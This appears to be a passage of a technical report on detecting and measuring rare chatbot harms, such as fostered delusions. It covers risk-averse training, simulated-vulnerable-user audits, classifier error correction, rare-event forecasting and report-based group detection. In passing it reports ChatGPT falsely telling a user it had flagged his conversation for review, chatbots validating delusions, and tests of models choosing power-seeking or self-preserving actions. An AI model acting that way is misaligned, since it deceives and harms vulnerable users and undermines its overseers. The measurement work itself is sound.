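Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, and it requires no groups. For a score Z and a fraction α,

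CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)]

where VaR_α(Z) is the value that a fraction α of outcomes fall at or below. For answer A, the worst 1% of users have an average value of −1,000 and the worst 10% have −99.1. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average of −9.01.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply this to a chatbot's answers by maximising

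E_x[CVaR_α(G(x, Y))]

where Y is a random answer to prompt x and G is its score minus the drift penalty. Earlier methods fixed α during training, but their model lets the developer change it afterwards. They also compared models trained with the older method. On a safety task, a model trained on its worst 10% of answers scored 8.5 when judged on its worst 20%, while one trained on its worst 90% scored 5.6. Caution had a cost on another task, which was to write positive film reviews. There the more cautious model scored 0.79 instead of 0.89 when judged on its worst 80%.

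Liu and colleagues trained with values of α between 0.1 and 0.9, mainly on a very small model. To produce one answer in a tail of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot would have to write about 10,000 answers to a prompt. A more basic difficulty is that this tail consists of different answers to the same prompt, and each answer has only one score. If the preference model scores A highly because 99 users like it, A will not be in the tail.

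Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address part of this problem by using a separate cost model, which they train on people's judgements of harmfulness. An existing method, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit:

max over π of E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones in that average. Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of costs, across all prompts, with that of the starting model. One version of their method, CVaR, gives extra weight to the highest costs. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, 97% of the CVaR version's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the CVaR answers were less helpful. The judge was the same cost model used in training. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to a new set of harmful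 prompts, the CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

The table applies these objectives to the invented case. B is worth 0 in every row.

| What training maximises | Value of A if benefits are known | Score of A from comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | −9.01 | +4.6 |
| Worst-off group, with the harmed user alone in it | −1,000 | strongly negative |
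| Worst-off group, with the harmed user and nine others | −99.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst 1% of users | −1,000 | cannot be calculated |

If the developer knew the true benefits, even training on the ordinary average would reject A. With only comparisons, training for the worst-off group rejects A only if harmed users outnumber the others in their group. A developer therefore needs a measure of severity at least as much as a new objective. The objective matters more for smaller losses. If the harmed user lost 50, A would have an average value of +0.49, and only an objective that gave the worst-off extra weight would reject it.

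### Testing with simulated vulnerable users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, developed a test called SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a vulnerable user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third grades the chatbot's behaviour. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims:

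- The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment.
- The aims were to have a belief confirmed, get approval for a risky action, find reassurance that made it easier to avoid something, depend on the chatbot, play down symptoms, or glorify distress.

Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users tried to draw out unsafe behaviour but were told not to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. The grader scored 13 kinds of risk from 1 to 10, including confirming harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and responding badly to self-harm.

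Overall scores for concerning behaviour were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, lower with depression and insecure attachment, and lowest with OCD. But the user's aim also mattered. Chatbots usually behaved well with simulated users who had OCD, except when those users sought dependence or help with a risky action. Chatbots showed concerning behaviour much less with simulated users who had the same six aims but no mental-health vulnerability. A test with only healthy users would therefore have missed much of the problem.

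Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its replies were also better for at least the next five turns. This suggests that a developer could reduce harm by catching the first bad reply, and that tests of single replies miss some of the risk.

Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and best, average score at 1.02 out of 10, GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 came last. Claude models had played the users and graded the conversations, so the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. All nine chatbots are now old, so the ranking is less useful than the method.

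A developer could run such a test before every release, but the test should set a limit for each profile rather than for the average. If the score for one profile rose from 2 to 8, the average over all 30 would rise by only 0.2. The test would also need more than three conversations per profile, because a failure that occurs in 10% of conversations has a 73% chance of not appearing in three.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

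Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of the exchanges. The doctors judged 80% of the users' messages to be broadly plausible or genuine. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the automated grader's and at 0.41 with one another's. The grader was therefore about as consistent with the doctors as they were with one another, but neither correlation was high. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

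The simulated users wrote plausible messages, but they were trying to make the chatbot fail, so the test scores cannot measure how often real users meet the same behaviour. The conversations were also short compared with those of people who talk to a chatbot for weeks. The researchers accessed the models directly, without the consumer products' memory, which might make behaviour worse, or their extra safeguards, which might make it better. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore recommend using the test alongside expert review and real-world monitoring.

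### When harmed users prefer the harmful reply

The invented case assumes that the harmed user votes against answer A. If that user likes A at the time and suffers later, A wins every comparison. Training for the worst-off group would then make the harm worse, because it would give harmed users more of what they prefer. Claude conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received higher approval, which suggests that users can like an answer that later harms them.

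The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed often knew about the risks and kept using the chatbot anyway. They valued that it was always available and did not judge them, but some also described dependence and one-sided validation. Many could not afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. Their continued use is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot was good for them, although taking it away might not have helped them either.

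A reasonable reply is that someone other than the user should judge harm. Developers could train a cost model on clinicians' assessments of severity and on what later happened to users, and keep users' ratings for matters such as clarity and tone. This would measure severity, which comparisons do not. It would not be foolproof, since the automated judges that Williams and colleagues used to filter training data missed subtle manipulation. It would also give clinicians a lot of influence over how a chatbot treats people who are not ill. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a system giving full weight to extreme preferences may cater to the people who hold them.

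### Groups that nobody has listed

Simulated profiles cover only the groups someone thought to include, and so does group training unless it infers the groups from raters' choices. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that training for the worst of the known groups gives no direct control over results for a group left off the list. For some omitted group, it either does no better than ordinary training or allows a worse solution. Similarly, SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles include neither a recently bereaved person nor a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, so a chatbot could pass every test and still harm both.

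Supporters can answer that monitoring would supply the missing groups and test cases. If relatives reported that a chatbot had encouraged bereaved users to believe they were talking to the dead, the developer could write a profile for that situation and test every later version against it. It could also check whether the simulated conversations developed in the same way as similar real ones in its logs. This answer is good, but it weakens the claim that training and tests should come first, because the first few bereaved users would already have been harmed. OpenAI likewise began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks only after the GPT-4o update had reached the public.

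## Whether a harm in one conversation in ten thousand can be counted

Developers have to count a harm before they can set a limit on it, tell whether a training change reduced it, or learn whether a few worrying reports describe a common problem. Reading random conversations is too slow for a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000, since a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 to be reasonably sure of seeing one case. Developers therefore use language models to classify conversations, but these models make mistakes far more often than a rare harm occurs.

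### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations (its recall) and clears 99.5% of harmless ones (its specificity). These figures are generous, since the clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with each other less than 80% of the time. The table shows the expected results for a million conversations at two rates of harm. One column uses the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues reported for severe reality distortion, and the other uses 1 in 10,000.

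| | True rate 0.076% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 760 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 684 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 4,996 | 5,000 |
| All flags | 5,680 | 5,090 |
| Share of flags that are real | 12% | 1.8% |

The harm is 7.6 times as common in the first column, but the classifier produces only 12% more flags. A developer that watched the number of flags would barely notice the difference.

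Social media companies have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless content makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore writes its classifier's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, and its staff check any sudden rise before trusting it.

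Published rates for chatbots depend on the same arithmetic. The 0.076% is the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. For at least half of those to be real, the classifiers must have wrongly flagged no more than about 1 harmless conversation in 2,600. The larger model could have met that standard while wrongly flagging about 1 in 190 of the conversations it received, because a first screen had already removed 93% of the sample.

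### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If a developer knows how often its classifier errs, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Let θ be the true rate, s the recall and c the specificity. The share of conversations flagged, p, combines real cases with false alarms:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

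Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With 5,680 flags in a million conversations, p is 0.00568, so

θ = (0.00568 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00068 / 0.895 = 0.076%

The correction recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example supplies the exact specificity. A small mistake about specificity ruins the estimate:

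| Specificity the developer assumes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | −0.036% |
| 99.5% | 0.076% |
| 99.6% | 0.188% |

If the developer assumed a specificity of 99.4%, it would expect 6,000 false alarms from a million harmless conversations. It has only 5,680 flags, so the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. A mistake about recall matters much less. If the developer thought the classifier caught 80% of cases instead of 90%, its estimate would rise only to 0.086%.

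*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, that is, when the classifier is little better than guessing. Here that figure is 0.895, so the classifier is good. The correction still fails because the whole estimate depends on the small difference left after subtracting 0.5% from 0.568%.

A developer normally estimates a classifier's specificity from a calibration set of human-labelled conversations. If the classifier wrongly flags 10 of 2,000 harmless conversations, the best estimate of its specificity is 99.5%, with a 95% interval from about 99.1% to 99.8%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.37%. Ignoring this uncertainty would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.06% to 0.09%.

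*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate an honest interval. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, and the model was right about 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a new random sample of the papers and calculate the share of pairs the model called similar.
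2. Draw new values for recall and specificity, to reflect the size of the calibration set.
3. Put all three numbers into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. A calibration set of this size can be adequate for counting something common, but it would be useless for a harm with a rate of 0.076%. To measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.01 percentage points, a developer would need people to label about 1.9 million harmless conversations, and a team that could read that many would not need the classifier.

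*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to narrow the interval by dividing the calibration set better between positive and negative examples. For a rare harm, nearly all the extra labelling should go to harmless conversations, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. The labelled conversations must also resemble the ones the developer wants to count, because a classifier may have 99.5% specificity on ordinary chats and much lower specificity on horror stories or role-play.

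If the classifier flags nothing, the formula gives no useful answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of automated agents handling customers' transactions. The model's recall was about 20%, and it flagged no faults in one set of conversations that contained some. If a developer is sure that recall is 20%, then 30,000 conversations without a flag put an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the rate of harm, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the rule of three gives for a perfect classifier. If the developer doesn't know the recall, the lack of flags sets no bound.

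### Choosing which conversations people read

A better approach is to use the classifier only to decide which conversations people should read. If reviewers read all 5,680 flagged conversations and make no mistakes, they find the 684 real cases. At five minutes each, this takes one person about 12 working weeks. False alarms then add reading time but don't affect the count.

The classifier has still missed 76 cases, which are among the 994,320 unflagged conversations. Reviewers can estimate an upper limit on the number missed by reading a random sample of those conversations. If they read 10,000 and find no harm, the rule of three puts the rate among unflagged conversations below 3 in 10,000, so the classifier missed at most about 300 cases. The true total is then between 684 and about 980 per million, which is accurate enough for most decisions.

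For a harm at 1 in 10,000, the same work gives a much wider range. Reviewers find 90 cases per million among the flags, and the upper limit on missed cases is still about 300 per million, so the total could be from 90 to 390 per million. Reading 30,000 unflagged conversations instead of 10,000 would lower the upper figure to about 190. A developer can therefore count such a harm to within a factor of about two, but only by reading a lot of conversations.

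A second language model can replace some of the human readers. Akpinar and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the replies their detectors had flagged in the Replika excerpts. About 38% of the flags from the simple first-stage classifier were right, compared with 76% of those from the two-stage detector. They checked only flagged replies, so they could not estimate how many cases the detectors had missed or how common the behaviour was. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. If it clears 99% of the first model's false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, 92% of the remaining flags are correct. If both models mistake fiction for delusion and the second clears only 80% of the false alarms, only 38% are correct.

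Classifiers usually produce a score, so a developer can sample high-scoring conversations more heavily. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations out of a million contain 600 of the 760 cases. Reviewers read 1 in 5 of those conversations and about 1 in 124 of the rest, roughly 10,000 in all. To correct for the uneven sampling, each case they find in the top group counts as 5 and each case in the rest counts as 124. The estimated total has a margin of error of about 290 cases either way, compared with 540 for a simple random sample of the same size.

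Pinterest samples its content in this way. Dobi and colleagues report that it increased the share of rule-breaking items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulation, however, relying too heavily on the scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did, because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the result.

### Messages, conversations and people

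The rate of a harm also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot for ten weeks, and the chatbot writes ten replies in each conversation. Twenty of the users slowly become convinced that strangers are watching them. The chatbot mildly agreed with each of these users' suspicions once a week for five weeks.

| Unit | Total | Number with a reply that agreed | Rate |
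|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| User-week (one user in one week) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| User | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

The harm affects 2% of users but only 0.01% of replies. A classifier that flags only severe replies would miss it entirely, because no single reply was severe.

Counting users instead of replies also produces false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations at random, a healthy user with 100 conversations has a 39% chance of at least one flag. Requiring at least three flags reduces this to 1.4%. In practice, false alarms are less random. A novelist writing about paranoia may be flagged every evening, and no simple threshold will separate that novelist from someone who is ill.

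The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania covers one week. The yearly figure would also be 0.07% if these were the same people every week, but about 3.6% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could find out by linking each user's data across weeks, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

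A developer must also measure its classifier's errors in the same unit it uses to count the harm. *Catching One in Five* measured recall for patterns of faults but used it to correct a rate per turn of conversation, so it describes the result as only a rough illustration. Dobi and colleagues count views and leave estimating the share of users who saw something harmful to future work.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

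In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on the random variation in a chatbot's answers. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by generating many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.

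Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values of p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, describes how such maximum values grow as a sample gets larger. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each prompt's p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
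3. Extend the line. The score that 1 prompt in n exceeds is ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

In effect, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor once more gives a p of 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000, and applying it again gives 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

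The team first tested this on prompts meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from far larger sets. They also tried the simpler method of fitting a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows their average errors converted to factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

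| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts with p above a chosen threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but an average error of 50 is still large. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, so some of the others must have been very far off. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and a forecast that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe.

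In a second test, the method estimated the share of system prompts that would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the log-normal method was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

Applying this to delusions would be harder. The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but people in a crisis bring weeks of history that a test may not reproduce. The researchers also never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the test. They mostly looked for specific texts or keywords, which software can recognise reliably. If a language model had to judge each answer instead, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe ones, even a perfectly safe prompt would appear to have a p of about 0.5%, and the forecast would be worthless.

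Jones and colleagues suggest running the method continuously on a chatbot in use, which would help with changes in what people ask. Their work does not seem to have a direct successor.

### Finding people is harder than counting them

A developer can estimate a rate from a sample, but it has to act on every flag to help everyone affected. If each of the billion users in OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* (September 2026) had one conversation a week, the classifier with 99.5% specificity would flag 5.7 million conversations a week. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read 480 a week, so OpenAI would need nearly 12,000 reviewers, who would spend most of their time on false alarms. OpenAI's actual team is tiny, according to the Pulitzer Center.

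An automatic response, such as suggesting a break, can reach every flagged user. But 88% of these users would not need it, so it must not harm a healthy person.

Allan Brooks's experience shows how a severe case can go unanswered. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts, which are more than a million words long. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

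The tools' flags show that a classifier could have found this conversation. So many of this user's messages were flagged that he would have exceeded even a strict threshold. Adler ran the tools afterwards, so the flags do not prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning and ignored it. According to the investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted, the company was not yet searching chats for signs of psychological distress in early 2025.

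Brooks also reported the harm to OpenAI directly. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to alert the company, and it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, it sent general advice about hallucinations, and a third attempt was no more successful. Adler told Fortune (2025) that people hope there are humans behind the system who catch the worst cases.

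Even when staff see the conversations, they may disagree about what to do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees debated whether to alert Canadian police about a user's violent chats months before a school shooting in February 2026, in which eight people died.

### Comparing one version with another

A developer can measure a change in a harm more easily than its absolute rate. If the classifier has the same recall and specificity for both versions of a chatbot, the false alarms largely cancel when the developer subtracts one flag rate from the other:

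p₂ − p₁ = (s + c − 1)(θ₂ − θ₁)

Suppose a new version doubles the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to 0.152%. The number of flags per million conversations rises from 5,680 to about 6,360. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 110 by chance, so a rise of 680 is easy to detect, even if the developer doesn't know the exact specificity.

An increase from 1 to 2 in 10,000 adds only about 90 flags per million conversations to a background of 5,000. To detect it with 80% power, an A/B test needs about 10 million conversations in each arm, compared with 235,000 if the classifier made no mistakes. The largest companies could run this test, but a company with a million users could not. With a billion users, it would take a week if 1% of them tried each version and had one conversation a week.

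Comparisons fail when a new version changes the classifier's error rate. If the new chatbot writes more vivid fiction and specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.49%, the developer gets 100 extra false alarms per million conversations, slightly more than the number of extra flags from a real doubling of a harm at 1 in 10,000. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example with a much more common behaviour. With an automatic scorer, the measured difference between two arms of an experiment was 11.3 percentage points. Correcting for the scorer's errors in each arm separately reduced this to 3.2 points, while the difference was 7.0 points when a language-model rater labelled both arms.

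Developers can guard against this by having people read a sample of flags from both versions without knowing which version produced each one. If 12% of the old version's flags are real and 20% of the new version's are, the harm has probably increased. If the total number of flags rose but the share that are real fell, the extra flags may be false alarms.

A developer can also track the same chatbot over time. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate from one week to the next. Those violations are probably more common than 1 in 10,000. For a harm that rare, even 100,000 labels a day with elevenfold oversampling would yield only about 800 cases a week. The smallest detectable change would then be about 14%, assuming no labelling errors.

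None of these comparisons can detect a harm that takes longer to develop than the test lasts. If users become dependent on a chatbot over three months, a one-week A/B test will miss it no matter how many people take part. The developer would have to keep some users on the old version for the full three months and count users instead of messages.

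## Whether reports can show which groups are harmed

A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 may be spread evenly, or it may fall mostly on one group, such as teenagers, bereaved people or people becoming manic. The overall rate doesn't show which, but the remedy may depend on it, because a developer can sometimes protect one group without changing the chatbot for everyone. A developer with a good classifier for the harm can count cases in its logs by group. For harms that happen after the conversation, or that nobody has yet defined, the developer has to rely on reports.

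*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for using reports to identify which groups are harmed. As reports about a system arrive one at a time, the analyst checks whether any group submits more of them than expected from its share of users. Groups can overlap, so a 16-year-old boy counts among teenagers, males and teenage males.

### From over-representation to risk

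Let u_G be group G's share of users and s_G its share of reports. The test flags the group if there is strong evidence that

s_G > β × u_G

where β is a factor the analyst chooses, such as 2.

A group may be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm. The group has its own ratio, ρ_G. Bayes' rule then gives

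s_G / u_G = P(report | G) / P(report) = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR_G

where RR_G is the group's relative risk, its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If the group's ratio is at most b times the average, and the group is over-represented by at least β, then

RR_G ≥ β / b

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a chatbot's users but files 8% of the reports, four times its share of users. If its members are at most twice as likely as the average user to report a harm, their relative risk of harm is at least 4 / 2 = 2. If they could be up to five times as likely to report it, the lower bound falls to 0.8, which is not evidence of extra harm. If they are at most half as likely, the bound rises to 8.

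The ratio ρ_G includes mistaken reports. If worried parents report many harmless conversations, teenagers' ratio goes up and the analyst needs a larger b. The method also works poorly for large groups. A group that makes up half of all users can't be over-represented by more than a factor of 2, even if every report comes from it.

Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the share of the group that suffers the harm. Let t_G be the reporting rate among harmed members and f_G the rate among unharmed members, each divided by the reporting rate of all users. If t_G is larger than f_G, the share harmed is at least

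(β − f_G) / (t_G − f_G)

For example, suppose 1 user in 100,000 files a report, 1 in 100 harmed members of the group does, and unharmed members file at the overall rate. Then t_G is 1,000 and f_G is 1, so an over-representation of 4 means that about 3 members in 1,000 have been harmed. If unharmed members instead file at four times the overall rate, the same over-representation gives an estimate of zero. Reports alone are not enough to determine the filing rate of either harmed or unharmed members.

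### A test that runs after every report

An analyst who runs an ordinary 5% test once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Running it ten times as data accumulate raises the chance to about 19%. A sequential test keeps the overall chance below a chosen level, α, however often the analyst checks the data.

The version that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect a profit if the group's true share of reports is β × u_G or less. The test statistic, ω, is the logarithm of the gambler's money:

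ω_t = ω_(t−1) + ln[1 + λ_t (x_t − β × u_G)]

Here x_t is 1 if report t comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ_t is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. An algorithm sets each bet from the earlier reports and bets more if the group keeps appearing. By Ville's inequality, a gambler with no advantage has a probability of at most α of ever turning £1 into £(1/α). The test therefore flags the group when ω reaches ln(1/α).

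With K groups there are K gamblers, and one of them may reach the threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction limits each group's risk of a false alarm to α/K, which raises the threshold for ω to ln(K/α). For 29 groups and an α of 10%, a gambler has to reach £290, which corresponds to an ω of 5.67.

In the chatbot example, with β at 2 and the largest allowed bet, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.96 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.96. On average ω rises by 0.0163 per report, so an alarm takes about 350 reports, about 28 of them from the group. Testing 1,000 groups instead of 29 would raise the number of reports needed to only about 570.

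But a flag confirms only the factor tested. The table shows what the analyst could conclude about the same group, assuming b is 2 and the bets are ideal. A real algorithm would need more reports because it has to learn how much to bet.

| Factor tested (β) | Relative risk implied by a flag | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | about 350 |
| 2.5 | above 1.25 | about 700 |
| 3 | above 1.5 | about 1,760 |
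| 4 | above 2 | no number is enough |

The last row follows because a group with a true share of 8% is not over-represented by more than 4. The bound of 2 in the example therefore requires knowing the long-run share of reports, which a developer can only estimate. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a small β and then trying larger ones. Rerunning the test on the same reports is statistically valid.

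Another, simpler test counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds the permitted share by a margin. With a wide margin, the false-alarm guarantee holds however many reports have arrived, but the test is slow to flag a group. A narrower margin makes the test faster, but the guarantee then holds only approximately, and only after many reports have arrived.

### The myocarditis test

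Dai and colleagues applied the tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine reactions. The researchers defined 29 groups by age and sex, set α at 10%, and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports needed and the date in 2021.

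| Group and factor | Count, narrow margin | Betting | Count, wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–29, β = 2 | 34 (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| Men 18–29, β = 3 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |
| Boys 12–17, β = 2 | 256 (10 May) | 241 (8 May) | 530 (30 May) |

The tests flagged boys later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

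According to *Assessment of Risk for Sudden Cardiac Death Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccination, particularly in young men, began to appear in April 2021. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) states that VAERS had received 1,226 reports by 11 June. On 23 June a US advisory committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the vaccines' benefits clearly outweighed the risk. The tests could therefore have identified the group weeks or months earlier.

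This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the tests after the fact, on a reaction they already knew to be important. Someone watching 500 kinds of reaction in 29 groups would have needed a threshold of 11.9 instead of 5.7, and roughly twice as many reports. Gargano and colleagues also note that myocarditis is ordinarily more common in males and in adolescents and young adults. Young men would have been somewhat over-represented even if the vaccine had been harmless, because the test compares a group's reports with its share of vaccinated people, not with its usual rate of illness.

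A second trial, on mortgages, shows how much reporting behaviour matters. Dai and colleagues simulated which of 183,000 applicants refused by three large US lenders would complain. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's finances were healthy. When healthier applicants complained more often, the betting test with β at 1.2 needed 638 complaints on average to flag one of 115 groups, and that group's true relative risk averaged 1.70. When applicants with the weakest finances complained most, one of the faster tests (with β at 1.6) flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05. In that simulation, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so an analyst who assumed that all groups were equally ready to report would have greatly overestimated that group's risk.

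### Other ways to search for harmed groups

Drug-safety and machine-learning researchers have developed other methods, which need different data and would find different things in a chatbot's records.

| Method | What it needs | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Subgrouped disproportionality analysis | Reports with the version, the harm and the user's group | A version that is worse for teenagers than other versions are |
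| Maximised sequential test | Cases as they occur, and the number expected | A rise in confirmed delusions among teenagers after a release |
| Tree-based scan | Observed and expected cases, arranged in a tree of categories | An excess among bereaved users, or only among widowed ones |
| Slice discovery | Conversations marked good or bad, with features or text | A mix of topic, length and time of day that nobody had listed |

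Subgrouped disproportionality analysis compares shares of reports within one group. Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, applied it to 15.4 million reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. In an invented chatbot version of their calculation, the database holds 10,000 reports:

| | All users | Teenagers | Adults |
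|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Reports of delusions | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| New version's reports | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| New version's delusions, expected | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| New version's delusions, actual | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The expected number of reports for teenagers is 50 × 10 / 500, or 1. Getting 14 reports instead of 10 across all users could easily be chance, but 8 instead of 1 among teenagers is a signal even by the strict standard that Sandberg and colleagues used to allow for many comparisons. They required a 99.9% interval that excluded chance in the subgroup, and a ratio at least twice that in the rest of the database.

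This method works without data on what share of users are teenagers. But if every version harmed teenagers equally, it would miss the harm, while the over-representation test could still flag teenagers.

Sandberg and colleagues assessed 354 of the statistical signals and judged that seven were worth announcing, including hepatitis in people over 75 who took the antibiotic ceftriaxone. They rejected many others because of alternative explanations. For example, men take leuprorelin for prostate cancer and women take it for endometriosis, so a difference between their reports may come from the disease rather than from sex. Similarly, teenagers might use a new chatbot version mainly for role-play, so a difference between their reports and adults' reports may come from the role-play rather than from age. The researchers also cite an earlier evaluation in which analyzing each subgroup separately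 detected known reactions better than averaging across subgroups, but they warn that a small database may have too few reports to divide.

### Sequential tests and scans with expected counts

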